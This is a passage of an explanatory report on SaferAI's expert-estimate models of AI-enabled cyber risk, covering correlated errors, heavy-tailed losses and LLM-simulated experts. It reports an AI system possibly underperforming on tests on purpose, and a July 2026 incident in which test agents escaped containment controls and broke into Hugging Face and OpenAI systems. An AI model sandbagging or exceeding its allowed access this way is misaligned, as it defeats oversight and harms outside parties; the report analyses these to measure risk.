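The experts' answers are the same in both columns, but the mean is 1.7 times higher when the success rates of the steps rise and fall together. If all five rates are 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, and if all five are 20%, it succeeds 0.03% of the time. The high combinations raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it, and they are much more common when the rates rise and fall together. The upper end of the range also rises, from 8% to 22%, so a regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that the attack's success rate was below 10% would reject the system if they assumed the rates rise and fall together, and approve it otherwise.

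Simulation also can't correct ranges that are too narrow. Suppose that in the earlier model, which multiplies ten quantities, each 90% range really has only a 60% chance of containing the true value. Even if the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the output range will contain the true value only about 60% of the time. A real 90% range would extend to about 70 times the median instead of nine times. Errors do partly cancel, but the simulation calculates how much error remains from the experts' stated ranges, so it underestimates the remaining error when those ranges are too narrow.

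### What makes estimates wrong together?

Attacker skill affects most steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all gangs succeed at each step 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average success rate at the first step is 50%. The skilled gangs are more likely to get through, so they make up 70% of those that reach the second step, where the average is 58%. By the fifth step it is 69%. Multiplying the five averages gives an overall success rate of 8.5%. An expert who gave 50% for every step, forgetting that weaker gangs are more likely to drop out, would imply only 3.1%.

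SaferAI's questions allow for this in principle, because experts estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. But they don't help if experts are unsure how skilled the typical gang is, because the success rates might then all be higher or all be lower than expected, while the simulation draws each one separately. Murray and colleagues say modellers could address this by adding a variable for skill that affects every step, or by using copulas, which are functions that link separate distributions. The team left copulas out of its cyber models for simplicity. Copulas would also require more estimates, since ten factors make 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own correlation.

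The team also did not model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although a higher success rate should attract more attackers. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the number of attackers is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and each attacker makes one attempt. The expected number of successes is 2 if the two are unrelated, but 2.5 if the higher success rate always comes with more attackers. In that second case, a model that ignored the link would underestimate the expected damage by a fifth.

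Experts can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. SaferAI took the baseline data for its cyber report from sources such as security companies, police, government agencies and the specialist press. If victims rarely report failed attacks, success rates based on what they report will be too high at every step. Adding experts who rely on the same data won't help much. If experts are equally skilled and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, averaging the estimates of *n* experts is only as good as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent experts. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8.

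The most serious shared cause may be a mistake about what the AI system can do. Testers might not try hard enough to bring out its abilities, a problem called under-elicitation, or the system might deliberately do badly in tests. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a mistake would matter more than any other input if they included it, because the mistake would make them underestimate the risk in every scenario at once.

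Suppose there are nine attack scenarios with expected damage of $100 million each, and a 10% chance that testers have missed an ability that would increase the damage tenfold. The expected total is $1.71 billion whether the chance of a mistake is independent for each scenario or one mistake affects all nine. But the chance that the total exceeds $5 billion is less than one in a thousand if the mistakes are independent, and 10% if one mistake affects every scenario.

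SaferAI takes all the values in a draw from one expert, which captures some of these links. An expert who expects attackers to do well at every step will give high values throughout. But this method only represents differences between the experts. If they have all underestimated the AI system, no draw will reflect that shared error.

### What overconfidence does to a rare risk

With ordinary success rates, overconfidence mostly makes the output range too narrow. With very small probabilities, it can also make the expected risk far too low. Suppose an expert gives a median of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance of some catastrophe, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the analyst fits a lognormal curve, its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is

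σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40

and its mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or 2.7 times. The expected risk is about 1 in 3,750.

Now suppose that ranges like this one really contain the true value only 60% of the time. In a bell curve, the middle 60% extends 0.842 standard deviations on either side, so

σ = ln 10 / 0.842 = 2.74

The formula would then give a mean of 42 times the median, but part of that mean comes from impossible probabilities above 1. Capping them at 1 reduces the mean to about 35 times the median, or roughly 1 in 290. The expert's central estimate has not changed, but the expected risk is 13 times higher than before.

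The corrected curve gives just under a 5% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100, but that part of the curve accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected risk. An expert could therefore be right that the risk is probably tiny and still greatly understate how much we should expect to lose.

Coverage of 60% is plausible given individual experts' past performance, although nobody has measured coverage for estimates of catastrophe probabilities. The analyst also chose the lognormal curve, and a curve with a thinner upper tail would give a smaller correction. Pooling already widens the range when experts disagree, so applying the full correction to a pooled range could count the same uncertainty twice. It would be better to use the correction to test how much the answer depends on the experts' confidence than to publish 1 in 290 as the risk.

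### Do more steps make better estimates?

Instead of multiplying estimates, an analyst could ask experts directly for the total, as the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger suggested to SaferAI. He would tell cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. He thought their answers would probably be more accurate than a total built from narrow questions about benchmark tasks and attack steps.

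Part of his argument is that experts can consider reactions the model leaves out. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will attack much more often. If losses become very large, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. AI could also help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one attack step would.

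SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree more readily on the answers. Roger did not think agreement was a good reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps lead to it. Using only the narrow answers hides that disagreement, because the organisers choose how the steps are connected. The team answered that experts who disagree about the total may have different attacks in mind, and that in its experience experts often interpret even narrow questions differently.

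Both explanations are possible, and a modeller could tell them apart by asking experts to describe the attacks behind their totals. If the descriptions differ, a clearer question should reduce the disagreement. If experts describe the same attacks but still give different totals, they disagree about the structure of the model.

The team cited *Uncertain Judgements*, a textbook on elicitation, as evidence that narrow questions work better. The textbook refers to studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996, which the team admitted are old and might not apply to its type of model. The team also said it was unclear whether the gain from easier questions remains when the answers are combined.

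Whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate depends on how much smaller the errors become and whether they are related. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of a total is typically wrong by a factor of 8, and the alternative is to estimate four quantities and multiply them. If the four errors are independent, splitting improves the estimate only if each quantity is typically wrong by a factor of less than 2.8. If the errors all go in the same direction, that factor has to be below 1.7. Splitting is therefore a good idea when it lets modellers use separate data for each part, but not when an expert has to make four guesses based on the same impression.

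Even if direct estimates were more accurate, they would not show which part of an attack a safeguard should target. SaferAI wants its model to show where the risk comes from as well as how large it is. The team would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the detailed model, but it has not had the time or money. Cybersecurity would be a good place to try this. Researchers could ask one group of experts narrow questions about a common type of attack, ask another group to estimate the total losses, and compare both answers with the losses victims later report.

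### The argument of "Dissolving AI Risk"

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay, treated a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as a chain of conditional steps, such as whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. It combined people's survey estimates for each step into many artificial forecasts, and used the uncertainty about the steps to argue that the danger from AI is probably lower than a single figure suggests.

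As a simpler example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. But half of the possible combinations have a risk below 1%, because at least two of their steps are at 10%. Only one combination in eight has all three steps at 90%, giving a risk of 73%, and it accounts for almost three-quarters of the average. In this example, the true risk is probably much lower than 12.5%, but there is a small chance that it is extremely high.

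The essay's results were similarly lopsided, with a 33% chance that the risk is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 35%. Its main figure was the geometric mean of the odds, about 1.6%. The ordinary average was 9.65%, about six times as high.

Critics objected that the ordinary average is the right figure for decisions such as placing bets or setting insurance premiums. There are good arguments for using the geometric mean to pool several people's opinions about a step. But once an analyst has a distribution over possible levels of risk, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of that distribution. The essayist replied that the choice between averages mattered less than the whole distribution, and that the distribution would change how funders should spend their money.

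This reply is only partly convincing, because very different distributions can have the same average risk. An overall risk of 10% might mean an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or it might mean a 10% chance that the risk is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. A safety programme that halves the risk at any level prevents the same expected harm in both cases. The distribution affects spending when funders can find out which world they are in, or when a programme works only in some worlds. If a test could identify the 99.1% worlds, funders could reserve nearly all their money for them.

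The low average also relies on independence. Suppose the steps in the three-step example move together, so that all three are at 10% or all three are at 90%. Half of the possible worlds still have a risk below 1%, but the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Something similar could happen with survey answers. People who think safe AI is very hard to build may also think unsafe AI would be very hard to stop. An artificial forecast that combines one person's answer to the first question with another person's answer to the second would lose that connection.

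## Do the estimates cover extreme outcomes and omitted pathways?

SaferAI's estimates probably leave out part of the risk from extreme losses, as the team acknowledges. The experts' ranges for damage per attack reflect only uncertainty about the average, not variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues expect this to make the total too low where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses account for much of the damage. Damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed.

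### Same average, different disasters

In the earlier worked example, 600 successful attacks a year cost $0.2 million each, for an expected annual loss of $120 million. The table shows two ways losses could average that amount.

| | Steady losses | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per successful attack | Always $0.2 million | $0.1 million, except for one attack in 100,000, which costs $10 billion |
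| Expected damage per year | $120 million | $120 million |
| Damage in a typical year | $120 million | $60 million |
| Chance of more than $1 billion in a year | 0% | 0.6% |

A model that reports only expected damage gives the same figure for both cases. But an insurer with $1 billion in reserves would survive every year in the first case and have a 26% chance of ruin over fifty years in the second.

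That assumes the expert knows the true average. In the heavy-tailed case, the $10 billion attack happens about once every 170 years. An expert who learns from past attacks will almost certainly have seen only $0.1 million losses, and so will put the average at half its real value. Murray and colleagues point out in their cyber report that an average should in principle include extreme events, but that people find it hard to judge intuitively how large and how likely such events are.

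Real losses vary more smoothly than this. Analysts often describe a heavy tail with a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is (*m* / *x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. The largest 1% of losses account for 10% of all damage if α is 2, and 66% if α is 1.1. With an α of 1.1, an expert who had seen 100 losses would have a 37% chance of having seen none of the largest 1%. The losses they had seen would then average about a third of the true average.

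### Simulating years as well as averages

The abstract of SaferAI's method paper gives "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a claim the method can support. But the team's single-loop simulation covers only *expected* damage, so a claim about a particular year needs the second loop that the team left out. A two-level simulation works like this:

1. In the outer loop, draw one possible set of facts, such as the number of attackers, their success rate and how losses vary. This represents epistemic uncertainty.
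2. In the inner loop, hold those facts fixed and simulate many years, letting chance decide how many attacks succeed and what each one costs. This represents aleatory variability.
3. Record the share of simulated years in which damage exceeds each level of interest. This gives one curve.
4. Go back to the outer loop and repeat with a new set of facts.

The result is the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted in 1981.

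Suppose an attack would cost $10 billion, and experts think its yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. In a single-loop simulation, every draw is an expected yearly loss of either $10 million or $1 billion. An official who mistook these draws for forecasts of yearly damage would think a $10 billion loss impossible. In the two-level simulation, that loss has a 0.1% chance each year in the safer case and a 10% chance in the more dangerous one, or about 5% overall.

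Keeping the two levels apart also helps analysts learn from events. If the attack happened once, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of the more dangerous case, and the chance of another attack the next year would be almost 10%. If experts had instead been certain that the chance was 5%, they would still put it at 5% after the attack.

An ordinary computer could easily simulate the ten million years required, which come from 10,000 draws in the outer loop with 1,000 years for each. Elicitation would be harder, because experts who already give hundreds of numbers would also have to describe how losses vary around the average.

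Murray and colleagues recommend modelling tail risks separately, though they do not describe a method. One common approach is to choose a threshold, say $10 million, and ask experts how often losses exceed it and how quickly losses above it become rarer as they get larger. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 costs more than $10 million. If a tenth of those attacks cost more than $100 million, and the pattern continues, one successful attack in 100,000 costs more than $1 billion. If only a hundredth of them cost more than $100 million, and that pattern continues, one in 10 million does. These two answers to the second question change the chance of a billion-dollar loss a hundredfold, and SaferAI does not currently ask that question.

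Extrapolating from smaller losses works best when the largest losses are bigger versions of familiar ones. A pattern found in losses of $10 million to $100 million may not hold for larger ones that happen in a different way, such as through a flaw in software that thousands of companies use.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even a model with a carefully estimated tail could be wrong about how a catastrophe happens. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They argued that readers should not simply adopt this number, because it is the probability of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. The total probability is

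P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe in that case is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one in a million. The report's own figure adds only another one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times what the report says. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far likelier explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

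*Probing the Improbable* uses the safety of particle physics experiments as its test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Even if an analysis had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were one in a billion, the total would be 10^−18, which is still tiny but 10^22 times higher than 10^−40.

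The correction matters only when the reported risk is very small. With the same two values of 1 in 1,000, it doubles a reported risk of 1 in a million but barely changes a risk of 1 in 1,000. It therefore has little effect on an estimate of a ransomware attack's success rate. It would matter a great deal if a developer claimed that its AI system had less than a 1 in a million chance of helping to cause a pandemic.

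#### Where could the two numbers come from?

Ord and colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Because many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues considered their own estimate of 1 in 1,000 rather optimistic.

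They also divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. For an asteroid impact, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculations produce the probability. The argument is sound only if all three are, so

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

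Some evidence on calculation errors comes from studies of hospital drug charts, which imply that about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues assumed that risk analysts are more careful and suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation. At that rate, an analysis with 1,000 such calculations would have a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. Most mistakes would not change the conclusion, though, so this figure is far too high for P(not A), which depends on whether the analysis is accurate enough for its purpose.

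For AI risk, the model is probably the weakest of the three parts. Researchers do not agree on how to structure AI risk models, and there has been no catastrophe to test them against. A figure as low as 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw would be hard to justify. A figure of 1 in 10 seems more reasonable, although it is also a judgement.

The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues assumed a value. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but does not make a catastrophe likely, so a reader should go back to what they would have believed without the argument. For example, they might have relied on the forecasting tournament's median estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If a new analysis put the risk at one in a billion and had a 10% chance of being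 seriously flawed, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,600 with the superforecasters' figure and 1 in 330 with the experts'.

This is also a weakness of the method, because the total depends mostly on the kind of judgement the analysis was supposed to improve on. In the original example, if both values of 1 in 1,000 could be ten times too high or too low, the total could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 90 million. The argument is a convincing reason not to trust the figure of one in a billion, but it does not provide a number to use instead.

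#### Two objections

Ord and colleagues accept that a possible flaw generally makes the risk more uncertain without making it higher. But when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the total. The reverse holds for a reported risk near 100%.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could show that a risk is tiny. They reply that a second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion.

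Independent arguments will be hard to find for AI because analysts often rely on the same benchmarks, incident data and small group of experts. If the two arguments had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a flaw, the total probability would be about 1 in 10 million, about fifty times higher than if they were independent.

### Routes and scenarios outside the model

More specifically, a model can be wrong because it omits a route to the outcome. Modellers can allow for this by including a leak term, the probability that something outside the model causes the same outcome.

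In the earlier example, attackers could get in with a deceptive email (30%) or through a software flaw (40%), and succeeded 58% of the time. Adding a 10% chance that they get in some other way raises this to 62%. The relative increase is much larger for a well-defended target. If each of the two modelled routes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, adding a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers get in some other way makes the total six times as high.

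Leaks also apply to steps that must all succeed. Suppose the modelled steps have a 0.1% chance of all succeeding, but attackers have a 1% chance of getting around them. The total chance of a successful attack is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the route the model omits.

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero in both cases to keep the first version simple, and do not claim to have included every route. But zero is still an estimate, and almost certainly too low. For common crimes, analysts could check their list of routes against the following year's attacks. If a fifth of successful break-ins used an unlisted route, they would know roughly how large the leak should be. Unprecedented attacks have no such record, so experts would have to estimate the chance of something they had not thought of. Giving a wide range for that chance would at least show readers that the modellers do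 not believe their list is complete.

A leak term does not help if a whole scenario is missing, and SaferAI modelled only nine of its 560 possible combinations. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can still help people compare safeguards, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit.

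Calling the figure a lower bound also assumes that the modelled scenarios are not overestimated. If the nine scenarios account for 60% of the real risk but their estimates are twice as high as they should be, the sum is 1.2 times the real total.

Attacks that have never happened are also hard to estimate. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the numbers of such attackers and attempts are both zero. Multiplying zero by an uplift factor still gives zero, so experts have to estimate absolute numbers without a baseline. The team says that modellers would need a different approach for threats that nobody has yet imagined.

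### When tests understate an AI system

A mistake about what an AI system can do would affect every scenario, because the system's benchmark result determines which expert estimates the risk model uses. If tests understate the system's abilities, the risk model uses estimates meant for a weaker system.

These errors multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the success rate and the damage per success are each 30% higher than the model assumes, the expected damage is 1.3^4, or about 2.9, times the model's estimate.

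The model could represent this uncertainty without new estimates of attack steps. Murray and colleagues note that the benchmark result can be a distribution over several levels instead of one value. A 20% chance of the error just described would raise the expected damage to about 1.4 times the original figure in every scenario.

The modeller would still need evidence for that 20%. Developers could compare a system's first test results with the best results anyone later achieved with the same system. This would show how often early tests underestimated a system's abilities, although a system that deliberately hid an ability might also hide it in later tests. Tests can also overestimate abilities, for example when a system saw a benchmark's tasks during training, so modellers shouldn't assume that every testing error makes the risk look smaller.

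### The Hugging Face incident

People are the attackers in all nine of SaferAI's published cyber scenarios. But in July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

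According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test problem. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

This incident is hard to fit into SaferAI's risk equation. The number of attackers in the equation depends on how many people want to commit a given crime, and the damage from ransomware depends partly on the payments attackers demand. A modeller would instead need to know how many tests developers run with capable agents, how often agents escape, and how much harm escaped agents do to outsiders. The assumption that attackers must first gain full use of an AI system does not apply either, because the developer had already reduced the safeguards.

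Experts had already suggested to SaferAI that an AI agent could be a new kind of attacker, and Jackson and colleagues had observed that existing cybersecurity frameworks do not account for AI systems that act on their own. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that their selection favoured familiar attacks, but thought this might be justified because new kinds of attack would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The Hugging Face incident happened about seven months later.

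Their judgement could still be right. Cybercrime causes an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year, so a single breach could be a very small part of the total. The nine scenarios were also meant to cover people's misuse of AI, and the incident is no evidence that the estimates for ransomware or invoice fraud are wrong. But it shows that a list of scenarios with only human attackers cannot support a claim about all the cyber risk from an AI system.

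One incident is also weak evidence of how often such events will happen. If they occur independently at a steady rate, observing one in a year gives a 95% confidence interval from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. It doesn't show how likely an agent is to cause a catastrophe, which would require far more damage than this type of break-in usually causes.

Near misses would give modellers more data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A count of these earlier escapes and of the tests in which agents stayed inside would be a good basis for a tenth scenario. Outsiders have examined only part of this record. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on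 how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

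## What have AI risk models built on expert estimates found?

The published models mostly find that more capable AI systems would make attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging, but the size of the increase is much less clear. In a study of epidemics and a study of computer worms, the median risk estimates rose two- to fivefold if AI systems gained certain abilities. In SaferAI's cyber models, two ways of obtaining the estimates gave increases that sometimes differed more than tenfold. Nobody has yet checked any of these risk estimates against later harm. But some of the experts also forecast when AI systems would gain the abilities, and the dates they gave already look too late.

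### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues estimated the damage from each of their nine attack scenarios at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, attackers get no useful help from AI. The "state of the art" level represents the leading systems of October 2025. By then, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks the company gave it, and an OpenAI coding agent had found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, a system can reliably solve even the hardest tasks on both benchmarks.

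In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual damage was higher at the October 2025 level than at the baseline. The largest relative increase was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI could already help them research their victims and write personalised emails. Expected damage was higher again at the saturated level.

The size of the increase depends heavily on who made the estimates. The ransomware attack on a small firm was the only scenario that both human experts and an LLM estimated. The humans' answers implied much larger increases in total damage than the LLM's, and the difference could be more than tenfold.

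The team's published baseline for the ransomware scenario uses best guesses of 10 gangs, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success, and $815,000 of damage per success. The damage includes $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, which assumes that 30% of victims pay $550,000. Multiplying these numbers gives about $104 million a year worldwide. Using PERT means instead of best guesses, with the ends of each range as limits, gives about $160 million. If AI doubled the lower figure, it would add about $100 million a year, but if AI multiplied it by 20, it would add about $2 billion. A tenfold disagreement about uplift could therefore decide whether a costly safeguard is worth buying.

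#### Where the increases came from

Because the model multiplies its factors, the team used logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase. In the earlier worked example, AI multiplied the number of attackers by 1.3, the attempts per attacker by 1.5 and the success rate by 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 31%, 48% and 21% of the total increase.

No factor was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Among the attack steps, AI seemed to help most with getting into the victim's network, running code there, and doing the final damage, but this varied widely between scenarios.

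The team also looked for signs that AI would let criminals attack larger and better-defended victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The estimated number of gangs attacking small firms rose with AI, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The results for attacks on power companies were mixed.

#### Why did two scenarios become less dangerous?

In two scenarios, espionage by a state's best hackers and ransomware attacks on large firms, expected damage was lower at the October 2025 level than with no AI. The LLM's written explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but such skilled attackers could presumably stop using a tool that made them less effective.

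The team found a second cause, unrelated to how useful AI is. The LLM often gave ranges that were much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges it had received. Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of gangs is 1/10/40, which has a PERT mean of 13.5 if 1 and 40 are treated as the minimum and maximum. An expert who thinks AI makes no difference might answer 8/10/12, which has a mean of 10. The best guess is the same, but the expected number of gangs has fallen by 26%. If the expected number of attempts and the expected damage per attack also fell by 26%, expected total damage would fall by 59%.

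This problem probably also makes some of the increases in other scenarios too small. It affects comparisons between scenarios too, because AI will seem to help least in those with the most lopsided baseline ranges. The team could avoid it by having the same simulated experts estimate the baseline, so that the ranges with and without AI had a similar shape.

#### How uncertain were the results?

In almost every scenario, the range of possible damage widened as AI capability increased. The team also calculated how much knowing the value of one factor would change the distribution of total damage. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on one of them, such as the number of gangs, would still leave a wide range.

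For the ransomware scenario, the upper tail of the human experts' distribution became heavier at each higher level of capability. This is reasonable, because nobody had seen a system at the saturated level when the experts made their estimates. The LLM's estimates did not follow this pattern, and their uncertainty was lowest at the October 2025 level. A reader who saw only the LLM's estimates might conclude that the effects of a much more capable system are about as easy to predict as those of an existing one.

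Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks deserve attention first. Using them this way is reasonable within a scenario, but comparisons between scenarios need more caution because the ranges differ in shape.

### How good were the inputs?

The nine human experts were a convenience sample of people who were available and willing. Experts who agree to spend weeks making estimates may have more faith in such models, or stronger views about AI, than the 34 who did not take part.

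#### Quantities and probabilities

The experts disagreed less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of gangs, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of how many new gangs AI might create has no similar limit. The experts estimated AI's effect on five technical steps of the attack, with baseline success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%. Even if AI made all five steps certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise only from 6.4% to 59%, or about ninefold.

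The experts' discussion suggests another reason, which is that knowing how networks are attacked doesn't settle how criminals choose their partners or weigh profit against the risk of arrest. Some experts argued that the main barrier for new ransomware gangs is being accepted by other criminals, and that AI can't change this. LockBit, a large ransomware group, for example, asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old ransomware code that anyone can download, but some doubted that victims would take an unknown gang seriously. The experts also disagreed about whether gangs would want to carry out many more attacks, since this might attract attention.

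Experts also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Their quantity estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable systems, which matter most in modeling catastrophic risk.

The experts did disagree about how likely the victim was to pay. Some thought AI could find more valuable data to threaten victims with, or write more persuasive messages. Others thought company policy and professional negotiators mattered more. Neither benchmark tests negotiation. Several experts also pointed out that developers now train AI systems heavily on technical problems, so a system could be excellent at hacking without being much better at persuasion.

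#### Did wide ranges indicate doubt?

The correlation mentioned earlier, between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group, varied across experts from 0.08 to 0.8. The expert with the lowest correlation gave ranges of about the same width whether their estimates were close to the group's or far from them, yet had as much influence on the simulation as anyone else.

But a low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, because an expert with better information than the others might be right to give a narrow range far from the group. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor. That expert may have concluded that the factor doesn't depend on AI capability, or may have been tired after making dozens of estimates.

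#### Two problems with the numbers behind the estimates

The team used a 10% success rate for two of its three estimates of yearly attempts, but the baseline's best guesses for the individual steps multiply to 6.4%. With 6.4%, the estimate based on past victims would rise from 350 attempts a year to about 550, and the estimate based on the gang's need for income would rise from 400 to 625, both above the team's high value of 500. The best guess of 200, which rests mainly on working time, might still be reasonable, but the high value looks too low.

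Converting benchmark scores into capability levels also required a rough approximation. On BountyBench, the team ranked the tasks from 1 (easiest) to 47 (hardest), mostly with an LLM's help. OpenAI's agent had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many ranks, starting from 1, could be added together without exceeding 113. The answer was 14, because the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105. The model therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them, and as unable to solve the three hard tasks it had solved.

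Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is imperfect. They note that the agent had three tries at each task, which makes its score too high for their purposes, and that the public results did not include newer systems, which makes the score too low as a measure of what AI could do at the time. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. Even if the experts' answers were all perfect, the model would still give the wrong result if the wrong answer were used.

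#### The test with false estimates

The SaferAI team planted three false estimates for the same reviewer, including the execution estimate described earlier. He lowered its best guess from 85% to 60%, which removed most of the error but was still above the team's original 50%. If a similar error remained in all five technical steps that AI might improve, each step's success rate would be 1.2 times too high and the overall rate about 2.5 times too high.

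Three false estimates are too few to measure how well review works. A reviewer who notices only half of all errors has a 12.5% chance of catching all three. At the usual 5% level, catching all three would not rule out a detection rate as low as 37%. Another reviewer might do much better or worse, and someone who knows that a document may contain planted errors will probably read it more suspiciously than usual.

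The test also used baseline values, for which there is at least some data. For AI's effect on the attacks, a single cybersecurity expert checked all of the LLM's estimates for implausible values. There were thousands of estimates, and the false-estimate test does not show how many errors a reviewer would miss among that many. A better test would give several reviewers a few dozen false values each, mixed with unaltered ones, and count the false values they missed and the unaltered values they wrongly changed.

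### Can language models replace the experts?

Murray and colleagues say that eliciting estimates from human experts for one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. For the simulated panel, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five profiles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and asked it to answer as each one. They used only one round, because a second made little difference to the quality of the answers.

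In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and at most 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Errors in quantities matter more because quantities have no upper limit and the model multiplies them together. If the simulated estimates of gangs, attempts and damage per attack were each half the human ones, expected damage would be an eighth as high, even if all the probabilities matched.

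The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate of AI's effect for a harder benchmark task than for an easier one. This makes no sense if they followed the instructions, because a system that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack. The LLM may instead have judged the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the team did when ranking them. The human experts could see all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers.

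The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. They may have agreed because the evidence points to one answer, but all five used the same LLM and are likely to share its mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five together would provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

The team checked the LLM's consistency by asking it about systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench. Its estimates based on the two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This helps rule out random answers, but an LLM that always underestimated AI's effect by half would also pass the check.

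#### Tests against known answers

In a revised version of *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz again tested how well panels of five simulated experts could estimate hidden benchmark scores. The table gives the results for panels using two leading LLMs, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. CyberGym is a third benchmark, in which AI systems try to trigger known software flaws.

| Benchmark | Correlation with the real scores | Average error of the panels | Average error from using the mean of the other systems |
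|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 points | 16.7 points |

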